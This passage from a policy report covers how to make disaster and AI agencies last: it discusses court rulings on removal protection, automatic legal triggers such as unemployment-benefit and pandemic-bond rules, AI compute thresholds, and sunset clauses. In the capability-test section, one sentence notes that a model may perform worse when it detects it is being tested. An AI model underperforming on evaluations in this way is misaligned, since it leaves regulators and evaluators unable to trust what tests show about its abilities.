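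Lewis then estimated how an agency's design affected its lifespan. His statistical model allows for the agency's size and function, whether Congress meant it to be temporary, and whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House when it began. It predicts the logarithm of survival time, so each coefficient converts into a multiple:

| Feature | Agencies with it | Survival time compared with a similar agency without it |
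|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% of the total | 1.6 times |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 39 | 4.1 times |
| Party balance | 23 | 3.2 times |
| Fixed terms | 59 | 1.5 times |
| Run by a board, with none of the above | Not reported | 0.5 times |

A board without other protections lasted about half as long as an agency with a single head. A board that also had fixed terms and party balance lasted about two and a half times as long. A reformer who sets up a board without these protections may therefore do worse than one who chooses a single administrator.

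These multiples are rough. Few agencies had a party-balance rule, so its true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 9 times, and the evidence for fixed terms is weaker. Congress may also insulate the agencies it already values most. Lewis argues that insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, but he had to assume that closeness because nobody could measure it across agencies. An agency can also survive in name after losing its staff and functions, as happened with FEMA's preparedness work.

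Lewis did not measure for-cause removal protection separately, which is the bigger problem for a drafter today. He studied fixed terms and party balance during a period, now over, when presidents generally accepted that they could not fire commissioners over policy.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018. He accused neither of misconduct, and told them that keeping them on would not fit his administration's priorities.

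Slaughter sued, relying on Humphrey's Executor v. United States, a unanimous Supreme Court decision from 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any of the reasons the statute allowed. Humphrey died before the case was decided, and his estate won his back pay. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so Congress could protect its commissioners from dismissal. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

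Lower courts followed that precedent and ruled for Slaughter. On June 29, 2026, the justices reversed them by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and its main argument has five steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
2. The president can't carry out the laws alone, so other officers have to exercise some of that power.
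3. The president answers to voters for what those officers do, and must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in Myers v. United States, a 1926 decision about a postmaster.
4. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. These are all executive powers.
5. The FTC's for-cause protection is therefore unconstitutional. As for the 1935 precedent, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it."

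Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, but worried about how much power the president had gained. Congress may have let these agencies write rules and judge disputes only because it thought the president would not control them. It would now need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take those powers back over a veto.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the modern government on the 1935 decision. She also explained that the other traditional features depend on removal protection because, without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members and can end a seven-year term at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

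The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency head. That could matter a great deal to a safety agency, because its technical judgements often come from people below the top.

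### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025, citing allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court held five to four that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

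The majority also upheld the board's for-cause protection. Early Congresses kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of presidential control, and Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. He and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

This exception is unlikely to help a new agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era before it protects other officials. An agency for pandemics or AI would have trouble finding one. Even the Federal Reserve's protection is limited. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still fire governors if they establish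 a legal cause more carefully.

### Accountability or continuity

Roberts's practical argument for presidential control is that voters need to know whom to blame. If commissioners share power and are hard to dismiss, no one might lose their job after a failure. He adds that an agency insulated from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress.

Lewis's theory predicts the same thing, and he saw it as a problem. If the agencies that presidents can least direct last longest, each new president will inherit a less manageable government. This is a serious objection to insulating a disaster agency. Its leaders might keep preparing for the previous catastrophe after the main danger had changed, and an elected president could not quickly redirect them.

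Sotomayor replies that a government also needs continuity and impartial administration. She points out that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC, whose priorities shifted from one administration to the next. Lewis cites Snyder and Weingast's study of the National Labor Relations Board, which found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control through ordinary appointments. The traditional design therefore took less away from voters than Roberts implies. It also protected programmes less than reformers might hope.

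Both arguments are stronger for some jobs than for others. An elected leader should answer for closing schools or ordering a company to withdraw an AI model, because those decisions place large burdens on the public. How many vaccine doses are usable and why a model failed are questions of fact, and people will have less reason to trust the answers if they come from an official whom the president can fire for giving them. So it makes sense to insulate the work of finding and publishing facts, and leave most orders and penalties to officials who answer to the president.

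In Britain, formal independence offers even less protection against a determined government, because a party with a majority in the House of Commons can usually change the law. Parliament gave the Health Protection Agency its own statute in 2004 and voted to abolish it in 2012. Its work passed to Public Health England, which was part of the health department. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that he would replace Public Health England too, and he needed no new law to do so. Lewis notes that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems therefore rely more on early benefits and organized beneficiaries.

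An American president normally needs Congress to abolish an agency that has its own statute, but after Slaughter, the president can replace the leaders of most such agencies without asking anyone.

### What a US drafter can still use

Congress can still require Senate confirmation for an agency's leaders and their deputies. This gives senators some influence over whom the president chooses, but it doesn't stop the president from firing that person later. A president can also leave a post empty, as happened with every seat on the Medicare payment board.

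Requiring professional qualifications can keep out people who know nothing about the subject. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of FEMA to have emergency management experience and at least five years of executive leadership. But in May 2025 the Trump administration put David Richardson, who had no background in managing natural disasters, in charge of FEMA without nominating him for the permanent post. A better law would apply the same requirements to anyone who runs the agency temporarily.

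Fee income can protect an agency from a hostile Congress but not from a hostile director, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows. The statute should require the agency to collect the fee and spend it on specified work, rather than let the director choose the amount. A court could then at least order the agency to comply.

Reporting lines are easier to arrange. Congress requires a few bodies, including the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to send their budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time. Legislators can then see what the specialists asked for before the president's staff cut it. The statute can also fix the agency's place in the government, though a position close to the president doesn't guarantee protection. The White House pandemic office, for example, had almost no staff by mid-2025.

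The Congressional Research Service suggests two further rules for boards. A quorum rule stops a board from acting with too few members, and a supermajority rule can force the president's party to win a vote from the other party. Both rules were safer when presidents could not fire the minority party's members. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, after Trump dismissed a member, and could not decide cases for months. A quorum rule suits a board that must approve something dangerous before it goes ahead, but it is a poor choice for a board that must act to stop the danger.

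Drafters could also add a fallback clause stating which powers would end, or pass to another body, if a court struck down the removal protection. In earlier cases, the justices struck out an unlawful protection but left the agency's powers intact, which gave the president control of everything Congress had meant to insulate. A fallback clause would avoid the veto problem that Gorsuch describes, although no court has ruled on such a clause since Slaughter.

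The president cannot dismiss state officials, so a state can still create a board with fixed terms and for-cause protection if its own constitution allows it. Several states could share the cost of technical staff. However, federal law could preempt such a board's authority.

### Bodies that only investigate

The majority in Slaughter left some room for independent federal bodies. Roberts wrote that not every office created by Congress has executive power, and he cited an earlier decision that treated "investigative and informative" powers as a possible aid to Congress's own work. That reasoning could cover accident investigators.

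The National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious test case. Its five members serve five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and its statute allows their dismissal only for cause. Its work is very different from the FTC's. It investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules or order an airline to follow its advice.

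Two of its other powers are harder to defend. The board hears appeals from pilots whose licences the aviation regulator has suspended or revoked, and Roberts treats deciding such cases inside an agency as an executive power. The board can also issue subpoenas and go to court to enforce them, and Roberts calls investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive". Sotomayor expects the ruling to apply to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and has no power to regulate. Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown, the transportation board's vice chair, in May 2025.

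The Court has not settled the matter, so anyone designing a new investigator should assume that the president may be able to fire its members. To give removal protection the best chance of surviving, Congress could limit the body to gathering evidence and publishing findings, and leave fines, licences and appeals to another agency. A separate incident investigator might fall outside the Slaughter rule, which would almost certainly cover a federal AI regulator with power to penalize companies. However, the investigator would probably need outside help when a company refused to hand over records.

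Another option is to put the investigator in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and the president can't fire them. Such a body can report on how the law is working but can't enforce it. Congress can also close it, as a new Republican majority did in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on science and technology since 1972.

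## Writing triggers that act without a new vote

A legislature can make some decisions in advance by writing an automatic trigger, a legal provision that starts or stops a measure when an indicator crosses a set value. Those decisions then depend less on who runs an agency or how much attention the subject still gets. The measure doesn't need a new vote when the emergency comes, and officials have less room to decide that the time isn't right. But legislators have to choose the indicator years beforehand. Some well-known triggers have switched off too early or paid out late, and officials have ignored others.

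### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The examples in the table come from one version of Extended Benefits, a US programme that gives unemployed people extra weeks of payments when jobs are scarce.

| Part | What the drafter has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What the law measures | A state's unemployment rate |
| Value | The level at which the law acts | 6.5 percent, and at least 110 percent of the rate in either of the two previous years |
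| Data source | Who produces the figure | The Bureau of Labor Statistics, from a monthly survey |
| Delay | How long the law waits for evidence | A three-month average, then about three weeks before payments change |
| Action | What starts | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits |
| Switch-off rule | What ends it, and how suddenly | Payments stop for everyone soon after the state fails either test |
| Override | Who can stop or change it | Congress or the state legislature, by changing the law |

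Drafters can easily take a trigger's data source for granted. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October because of that autumn's government shutdown. A statute should therefore name a substitute source and specify what happens if a figure is missing.

Even the rounding method can determine whether a trigger activates. One test compares current figures with those from earlier years, and the Department of Labor (2016) issued a rule to round that ratio to two decimal places instead of truncating it. A ratio of 1.096 fails a 110 percent test when truncated to 1.09 but passes when rounded to 1.10.

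### Extended Benefits

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to add further weeks in bad times, and the federal government and the states normally split the cost equally. The programme uses two different rates:

Insured unemployment rate = 100 × (average weekly number of people claiming regular benefits over 13 weeks) ÷ (number of jobs covered by the insurance)

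Total unemployment rate = 100 × (people looking for work) ÷ (people looking for work + people with jobs), averaged over three months

The first formula follows the worksheet in the Department of Labor's *UI Report Handbook No. 401* (2019). The second uses survey answers, so it includes unemployed people who don't claim benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) sets out how each rate can start the payments:

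- In every state, the insured rate must be at least 5 percent, and at least 120 percent of its average for the same 13 weeks in the two previous years.
- A state may also choose to start payments when the insured rate reaches 6 percent, with no comparison.
- A state may also choose to use the total rate. Benefits last 13 more weeks at 6.5 percent and 20 more weeks at 8 percent, provided that the rate is at least 110 percent of its level in the same months of either of the two previous years.

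Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, relay an explanation for the look-back, the comparison with earlier years. Seasonally adjusting every state's weekly claims was difficult and expensive, and comparing the same weeks in different years made it unnecessary. That reason doesn't apply to the total unemployment rate, because statisticians already adjust it for the season.

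Because of the look-back, benefits start when unemployment rises but stop if it stays high. Suppose a state's rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent and remains there. In the first year the ratio is 200 percent, so benefits start. After two more years the state is comparing 10 percent with 10 percent, so the ratio falls to 100 percent and benefits stop, even though jobs are as scarce as before.

This happened after the 2008 financial crisis. The figures below come from the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2011*, which took effect on October 2, 2011.

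| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Total unemployment rate | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Compared with one year earlier | 94% | 97% |
| Compared with two years earlier | 93% | 103% |
| Compared with three years earlier | 155% | 167% |
| Earlier years that counted | 2 | 3 |
| Extended Benefits | Off since June | On, for 20 weeks |

Arizona's rate was well above 8 percent, but it had been about 9.9 percent a year earlier (9.3 ÷ 0.94). To qualify, Arizona would have needed a rate of about 10.9 percent (9.9 × 1.10). Unemployed people in Arizona lost their benefits because the two previous years had been just as bad.

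California passed only because it could count a third year back, when its rate was about 7.2 percent. With the normal two years, it would have needed a rate of 12.8 percent.

### Fixes that expired

Congress had added the third year as a temporary fix in December 2010 and later extended the option through 2013. The extra year helped only while the comparison reached back to a time before unemployment had soared, and by spring 2012 even a three-year comparison started in 2009. The Federal Register's *Announcement Regarding States Triggering "Off" in the Emergency Unemployment Compensation 2008 Program* (2012) lists eight states, including California, Florida and Texas, that failed the test on data released that April. Nearly 100,000 Californians lost their benefits in May 2012, when the state's unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, higher than the 9.7 percent when the benefits started in 2009.

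The insured rate has a different defect. Since 1980 it has left out people who have used up their regular benefits and moved on to extended ones. As a recession drags on, more people move to extended benefits, so the rate can fall without anyone finding a job. In Minnesota, the official rate fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020, which switched the programme off. Bell and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been 7.41 percent with people on extended benefits included.

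By April 2021, the same defect had ended Extended Benefits early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving them. Some of these people could move to a temporary federal programme, so fewer lost all support, but nobody knows how many.

Cost also affected which triggers states used. Only ten states had the total-rate option before the pandemic, when states that adopted it had to pay half the cost of any extra benefits. Congress then temporarily paid the whole cost, and about half the states had the option by early 2021. Thirteen of them wrote their new triggers to expire when the federal money ended. The permanent rules, including the look-back and the sudden cut-off, were still in place in July 2026. No state has paid Extended Benefits for a period of unemployment since April 2022.

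### The case for a simpler rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed a trigger that is much easier to check. It compares the three-month average of the national unemployment rate with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months. If the average has risen by at least 0.50 percentage points, for example from 3.6 to 4.1 percent, a recession has probably begun.

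In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm proposed that this signal trigger payments to the public worth 0.7 percent of national output. Payments in later years would require a cumulative rise in the unemployment rate of at least 2 percentage points.

In August 2024 the rule gave what looks like a false alarm. Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator* (2024) quotes Sahm saying on the radio that the rule indicated a recession but she did not think there was one. The economy kept growing for the rest of the year. If her 2019 proposal had been law, the government would have sent out about $200 billion. That would be a costly mistake for a stimulus programme, but less so for extra weeks of unemployment benefits, which go only to people still out of work.

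Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, tested several automatic triggers against simulated work histories covering 2001 to 2015. A national rule worked better than separate state rules because early estimates of state unemployment are very noisy. In about half the cases where the national rule started benefits, state unemployment rose by at least another percentage point within six months, and it never fell. Rules based on state figures often started benefits just before unemployment levelled off or declined.

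Automatic triggers do less well in their comparison with Congress. For a similar total cost, the extensions Congress passed in past recessions reached people when jobs were harder to find. But those emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. The best argument for a trigger may therefore be that people can rely on it, even if its timing is slightly worse than that of a legislature that happens to act in time.

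Automatic extensions would add almost nothing to what Congress has usually ended up spending. But official forecasters compare a bill with current law, which doesn't include the emergency extensions Congress will probably pass later, so the automatic version looks expensive when it comes up for a vote.

Sahm's rule shouldn't decide when benefits stop, because it also compares the present with the recent past. If unemployment rose to 10 percent and stayed there for more than a year, the reading would fall to zero. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 avoids this problem by using the rule only as one way to start benefits. According to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Michael Bennet's office, state or national unemployment of 5.5 percent would also start them, regardless of earlier rates. The insured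 unemployment rate would include people on extended benefits, and anyone already receiving those benefits could finish them after the trigger switched off. Congress had not passed the bill by July 2026.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries. Part of it worked as insurance. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

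- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
- Cases in borrowing countries were growing exponentially, as judged by a private company, AIR Worldwide.

On April 9, 2020, the World Bank announced that COVID-19 had failed the growth test. By then the disease had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide, Gulf Times reported. A week later, AIR found that the outbreak had passed, using data for the two weeks starting on March 31. On April 27 the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and all of the money had reached them by the end of September.

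That was the maximum for a coronavirus, although the insurance covered up to $425 million in total. A coronavirus could trigger payment of all of the $150 million class of contracts but only 16.67 percent of the $275 million class, a total of $195.84 million. The payout averaged about $3 million per country.

The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the facility slow and complicated. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions. But countries with few tests report few cases, which weakens this defence. The facility was still a decent deal financially, since donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out almost twice that.

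The design was the more serious problem. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so the waiting period alone ruled out an early response. Requiring deaths in a second country also kept the insurance from paying for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020. The facility did send $61.4 million for Ebola from a separate, committee-controlled cash fund that could transfer money within days of a decision. The World Bank did not renew the insurance in July 2020, and the whole facility closed the following April.

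### Triggers that officials ignored or softened

In 2003 Congress created a trigger to restrain the cost of Medicare. Each year the programme's trustees forecast what share of its spending will be funded by general taxes rather than dedicated income such as payroll taxes and premiums. If they forecast two years in a row that the general-tax share will pass 45 percent within seven years, they issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president must then send Congress a bill in response, and Congress is supposed to consider it under fast-track rules.

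The first warning came in 2007. President George W. Bush sent a bill the following February, but the House voted that summer to suspend the fast-track rules. The Obama administration treated the president's duty as advisory, arguing that the Constitution lets presidents decide which bills to recommend. The trustees kept issuing warnings without much effect. The indicator worked as Congress intended, but it led only to a request for another law, and Medicare stayed the same if the request failed.

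Congress gave regulators much firmer instructions for failing banks. After the thrift crisis, in which regulators had let weak institutions stay open, a 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action". It sorts banks into five groups by their capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses. An undercapitalized bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally must take control within 90 days.

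Regulators could still influence the figure. In May 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision let the California lender IndyMac record an $18 million payment from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the "well capitalized" group and delayed restrictions on some of its borrowing. IndyMac failed two months later, and Congress abolished the regulator in 2010.

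Capital also gives a late warning because banks can take a long time to admit losses. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, since its official ratio left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. Still, the 1991 law gives regulators a deadline and a default action, which the Medicare warning never did. Similar triggers would be more reliable if an outside auditor checked the figure and officials had to publish their reasons for any exception.

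### Compute thresholds

AI laws need a way to identify the models that could do the most damage before anyone has used them. Most use a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, counted in operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers. The thresholds are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Law | Value | Main effect | How the value can change |
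|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings testing, security and reporting duties | The European Commission can amend it, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with further duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature must amend the law, on yearly advice from a state department starting in 2027 |
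| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, starting in 2027 | The legislature must amend the law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Developers must assess and reduce risks | The government can amend a decree |

The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10^26. In Europe, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that the threshold is only one of several ways to identify such a model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

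#### Estimating the number

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

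Another method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ (number of chips) × (operations per second at full speed) × (share of that speed achieved) × (seconds)

For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days, would perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. When a company reveals none of these figures, the research group Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. Such an estimate may be good enough for a researcher, but a regulator would need the developer's own records to decide whether a law applies.

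#### Why the measure erodes

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take only 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end. Because the range is so wide, a statute can't set a reliable schedule for lowering a compute threshold.

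Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, can produce similar abilities with much less computation than training from scratch. SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning toward the total computation, but this adds little.

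A model can also gain ability after training by using more computation when it runs, to reason for longer or to try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by doing more work on each question. A training threshold of 10^25 operations would catch only the second model. This kind of computation is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity available for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

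As a remedy, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of the computation used in training and the computation used afterwards, with a weight for each. This would give a better estimate of what a model can do, but it would be an awkward legal test. A developer knows how much computation it used in training, but customers partly decide how much is used afterwards. The law could therefore cover a model when one company uses it but not when another does.

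#### How many models exceed each value

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives these counts and forecasts for released models.

| Value | April 2025 | End of 2028, middle estimate | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Current totals are uncertain because many companies no longer publish how much compute they use for training. If the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown at a steady rate since April 2025, in line with the forecast, it should now be about 65. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

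#### Which way to revise

Falling costs are a reason to lower the computation threshold, because a dangerous model may soon need less computation than the law specifies. But the number of models is also growing, so a rule meant for a few leading developers will start to cover many ordinary products, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the law. The value has to fall as algorithms improve if the law should cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it has to rise if the law should cover only the most advanced models of the day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to settle the purpose first and to allow for changing the value and replacing the measure.

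The EU's procedure is the quicker of the two main approaches because the Commission doesn't need a new statute. California's department can only make recommendations, which legislators can ignore much as Congress ignored the Medicare warnings. But the power to revise a value doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Ansari still listed the EU's threshold as 10^25 in September 2026, although frontier AI had advanced considerably since the law passed in 2024.

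### Capability tests and incidents

A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability in a test, or when it causes harm. Each approach has its own weaknesses.

| Trigger | Earliest warning | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training starts | It misses small models that are unusually capable | Deciding which developers must submit to testing |
| Capability test | During or after training | A test can miss an ability, and someone has to run it honestly | Requiring particular safeguards |
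| Incident | After something goes wrong | It is late and depends on reporting | Starting an investigation |

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than the size of a training run. The Mythos episode in 2026 is a good argument for them, because officials reacted to what the model could do. But a model that fails a test may still have the ability, either because the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it or because the model performs worse when it detects that it is being tested. Tests also go out of date quickly. If developers test their own models, the companies that the rule would burden also produce the figure that triggers it, which is how IndyMac's capital came to look better than it was.

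*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends keeping compute as the main trigger and using tests to adjust it. Evaluators could regularly test the strongest models just below the threshold. If any showed an ability the law was meant to control, the regulator would have to lower the threshold or explain publicly why it hadn't. This would still not cover small models, so the regulator would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

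Incidents are the most convincing evidence of a risk, since it is hard to call a risk imaginary after it has hurt people. But they are a poor basis for prevention because, like the World Bank's death counts, they register the danger only after the harm is done. A trigger that counts reported incidents could also penalize honest developers, because one that reports everything would reach the limit before one that hides its failures. Counting reports from customers, hospitals and whistleblowers as well would help, as would making the first automatic step an independent investigation instead of a penalty.

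Automatic action makes most sense when a false alarm would do little harm and delay could do serious harm, as with extra testing or the release of money already set aside. Mistakenly ordering a company to shut down a widely used model could do much more harm, because hospitals and other essential services may depend on it. For such emergency powers, a trigger could instead require a named official to decide within a few days and publish the reasons, with temporary safeguards in force until then.

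## Setting expiry dates and leaving room to correct mistakes

A legislature can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. Laws written in a crisis are obvious candidates because legislators know they are acting in haste.

If the law is permanent, a mistake made in the first weeks after a disaster can stay in force for decades, since repeal is so difficult. But if the law has to be renewed, a useful measure may end because Congress doesn't get round to renewing it. The main US law on pandemic preparedness shows how this can happen.

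### The lapse of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006. Congress had already reorganized emergency management after September 11 and Hurricane Katrina, and fears of an avian flu pandemic in 2005 had prompted studies that found state and local health departments unprepared. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) explains that the law put the federal health department in charge of the medical side of a federal emergency response. The law also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop and manufacture medical countermeasures.

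Many of the law's provisions had expiry dates, and Congress twice updated the law when renewing them. The 2013 renewal followed the H1N1 flu pandemic and added measures for children's medical needs. The 2019 renewal followed outbreaks of Ebola and Zika and added several programmes on infectious disease. It ran until September 2023, but Congress missed the deadline for the next renewal, which was the natural occasion to apply the lessons of COVID-19.

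#### What ended and what continued

Most of the provisions that expired were authorizations. Congress can keep voting money for a programme after its authorization ends, and it did. Seven other provisions do stop working on their expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) lists them:

- A power to let states and tribes temporarily reassign certain public health staff in an emergency.
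- A power to hire people directly for the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters.
- A rule that keeps sensitive information held by BARDA out of public-records requests.
- An antitrust exemption that lets companies meet with officials to plan the development of emergency products.
- Three advisory committees, on children, older people and people with disabilities in disasters.

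Congress kept funding the programmes. For 2026 it gave about $1 billion each to BARDA and the national stockpile, $307 million to hospital preparedness and $79 million to the disaster medical system, according to the *2026 HHS Funding Update* (2026) from ACEP, the emergency physicians' association. The medical system's last authorization, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, The Public Health and Welfare*, was for $57.4 million a year and ended in 2023. The system's 2026 funding was 38 percent higher than that.

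The preparedness agency (ASPR) also kept working. In 2026 Super Typhoon Sinlaku flooded one of the two dialysis centres on Saipan, a US island in the Pacific. ASPR's regional staff helped arrange treatment for the flooded centre's patients at the other centre, and found a generator when that centre lost power. ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) says that every patient survived and that the Act gave the agency the authority for such work.

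#### Why renewal stalled

In July 2023 a House committee approved two renewal bills, mostly with Republican votes, and its Democrats introduced their own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) records. The parties disagreed most about drug shortages. Democrats wanted to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power to deal with them, but Republicans distrusted the agency after the pandemic and thought the subject belonged elsewhere. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the health subcommittee, told Axios in January 2024 that the disagreement had "kept us from getting Democrat votes".

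The disputed text, on drug shortages, took up only 3 of the 49 sections in the Senate HELP Committee's bill, according to the committee's summary, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*. The bill would have required manufacturers to warn the FDA within ten business days if they were likely to run short, and to identify who made their active ingredients. Other sections covered wastewater testing, compensation for vaccine injuries, long COVID, laboratory accidents and a study of AI threats to health security.

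A renewal that everyone expects to pass attracts proposals that could not pass alone. In a letter, the Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026) urged the next bill's sponsors to attach separate legislation on antibiotic resistance, citing the "must-pass" nature of past renewals. It also asked them to remove the expiry date from one of BARDA's powers.

Conservative Republicans in the House Freedom Caucus also opposed a vote unless it came with spending cuts, a commission on vaccine liability and the release of more COVID-19 data. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate committee, objected to a scheme that rewards drug companies with faster FDA reviews. In December 2024 congressional leaders put a renewal into a year-end spending package, but they took it out after members of President-elect Trump's transition team complained about the package's size and scope (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of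 PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*).

Congress extended the seven provisions at least five times between January 2024 and February 2026, for seven weeks to eleven months at a time. Two of those extensions came after the provisions had expired. The provisions first lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the government shut down, and Congress revived them about six weeks later in a funding deal that the Arizona Public Health Association's *What the New Funding Deal Means for Public Health* (2025) describes. They lapsed again on January 30, 2026, a few days before Congress passed the next extension, which McDermott+'s *Key takeaways* (2026) covers. The provisions now expire on December 31, 2026.

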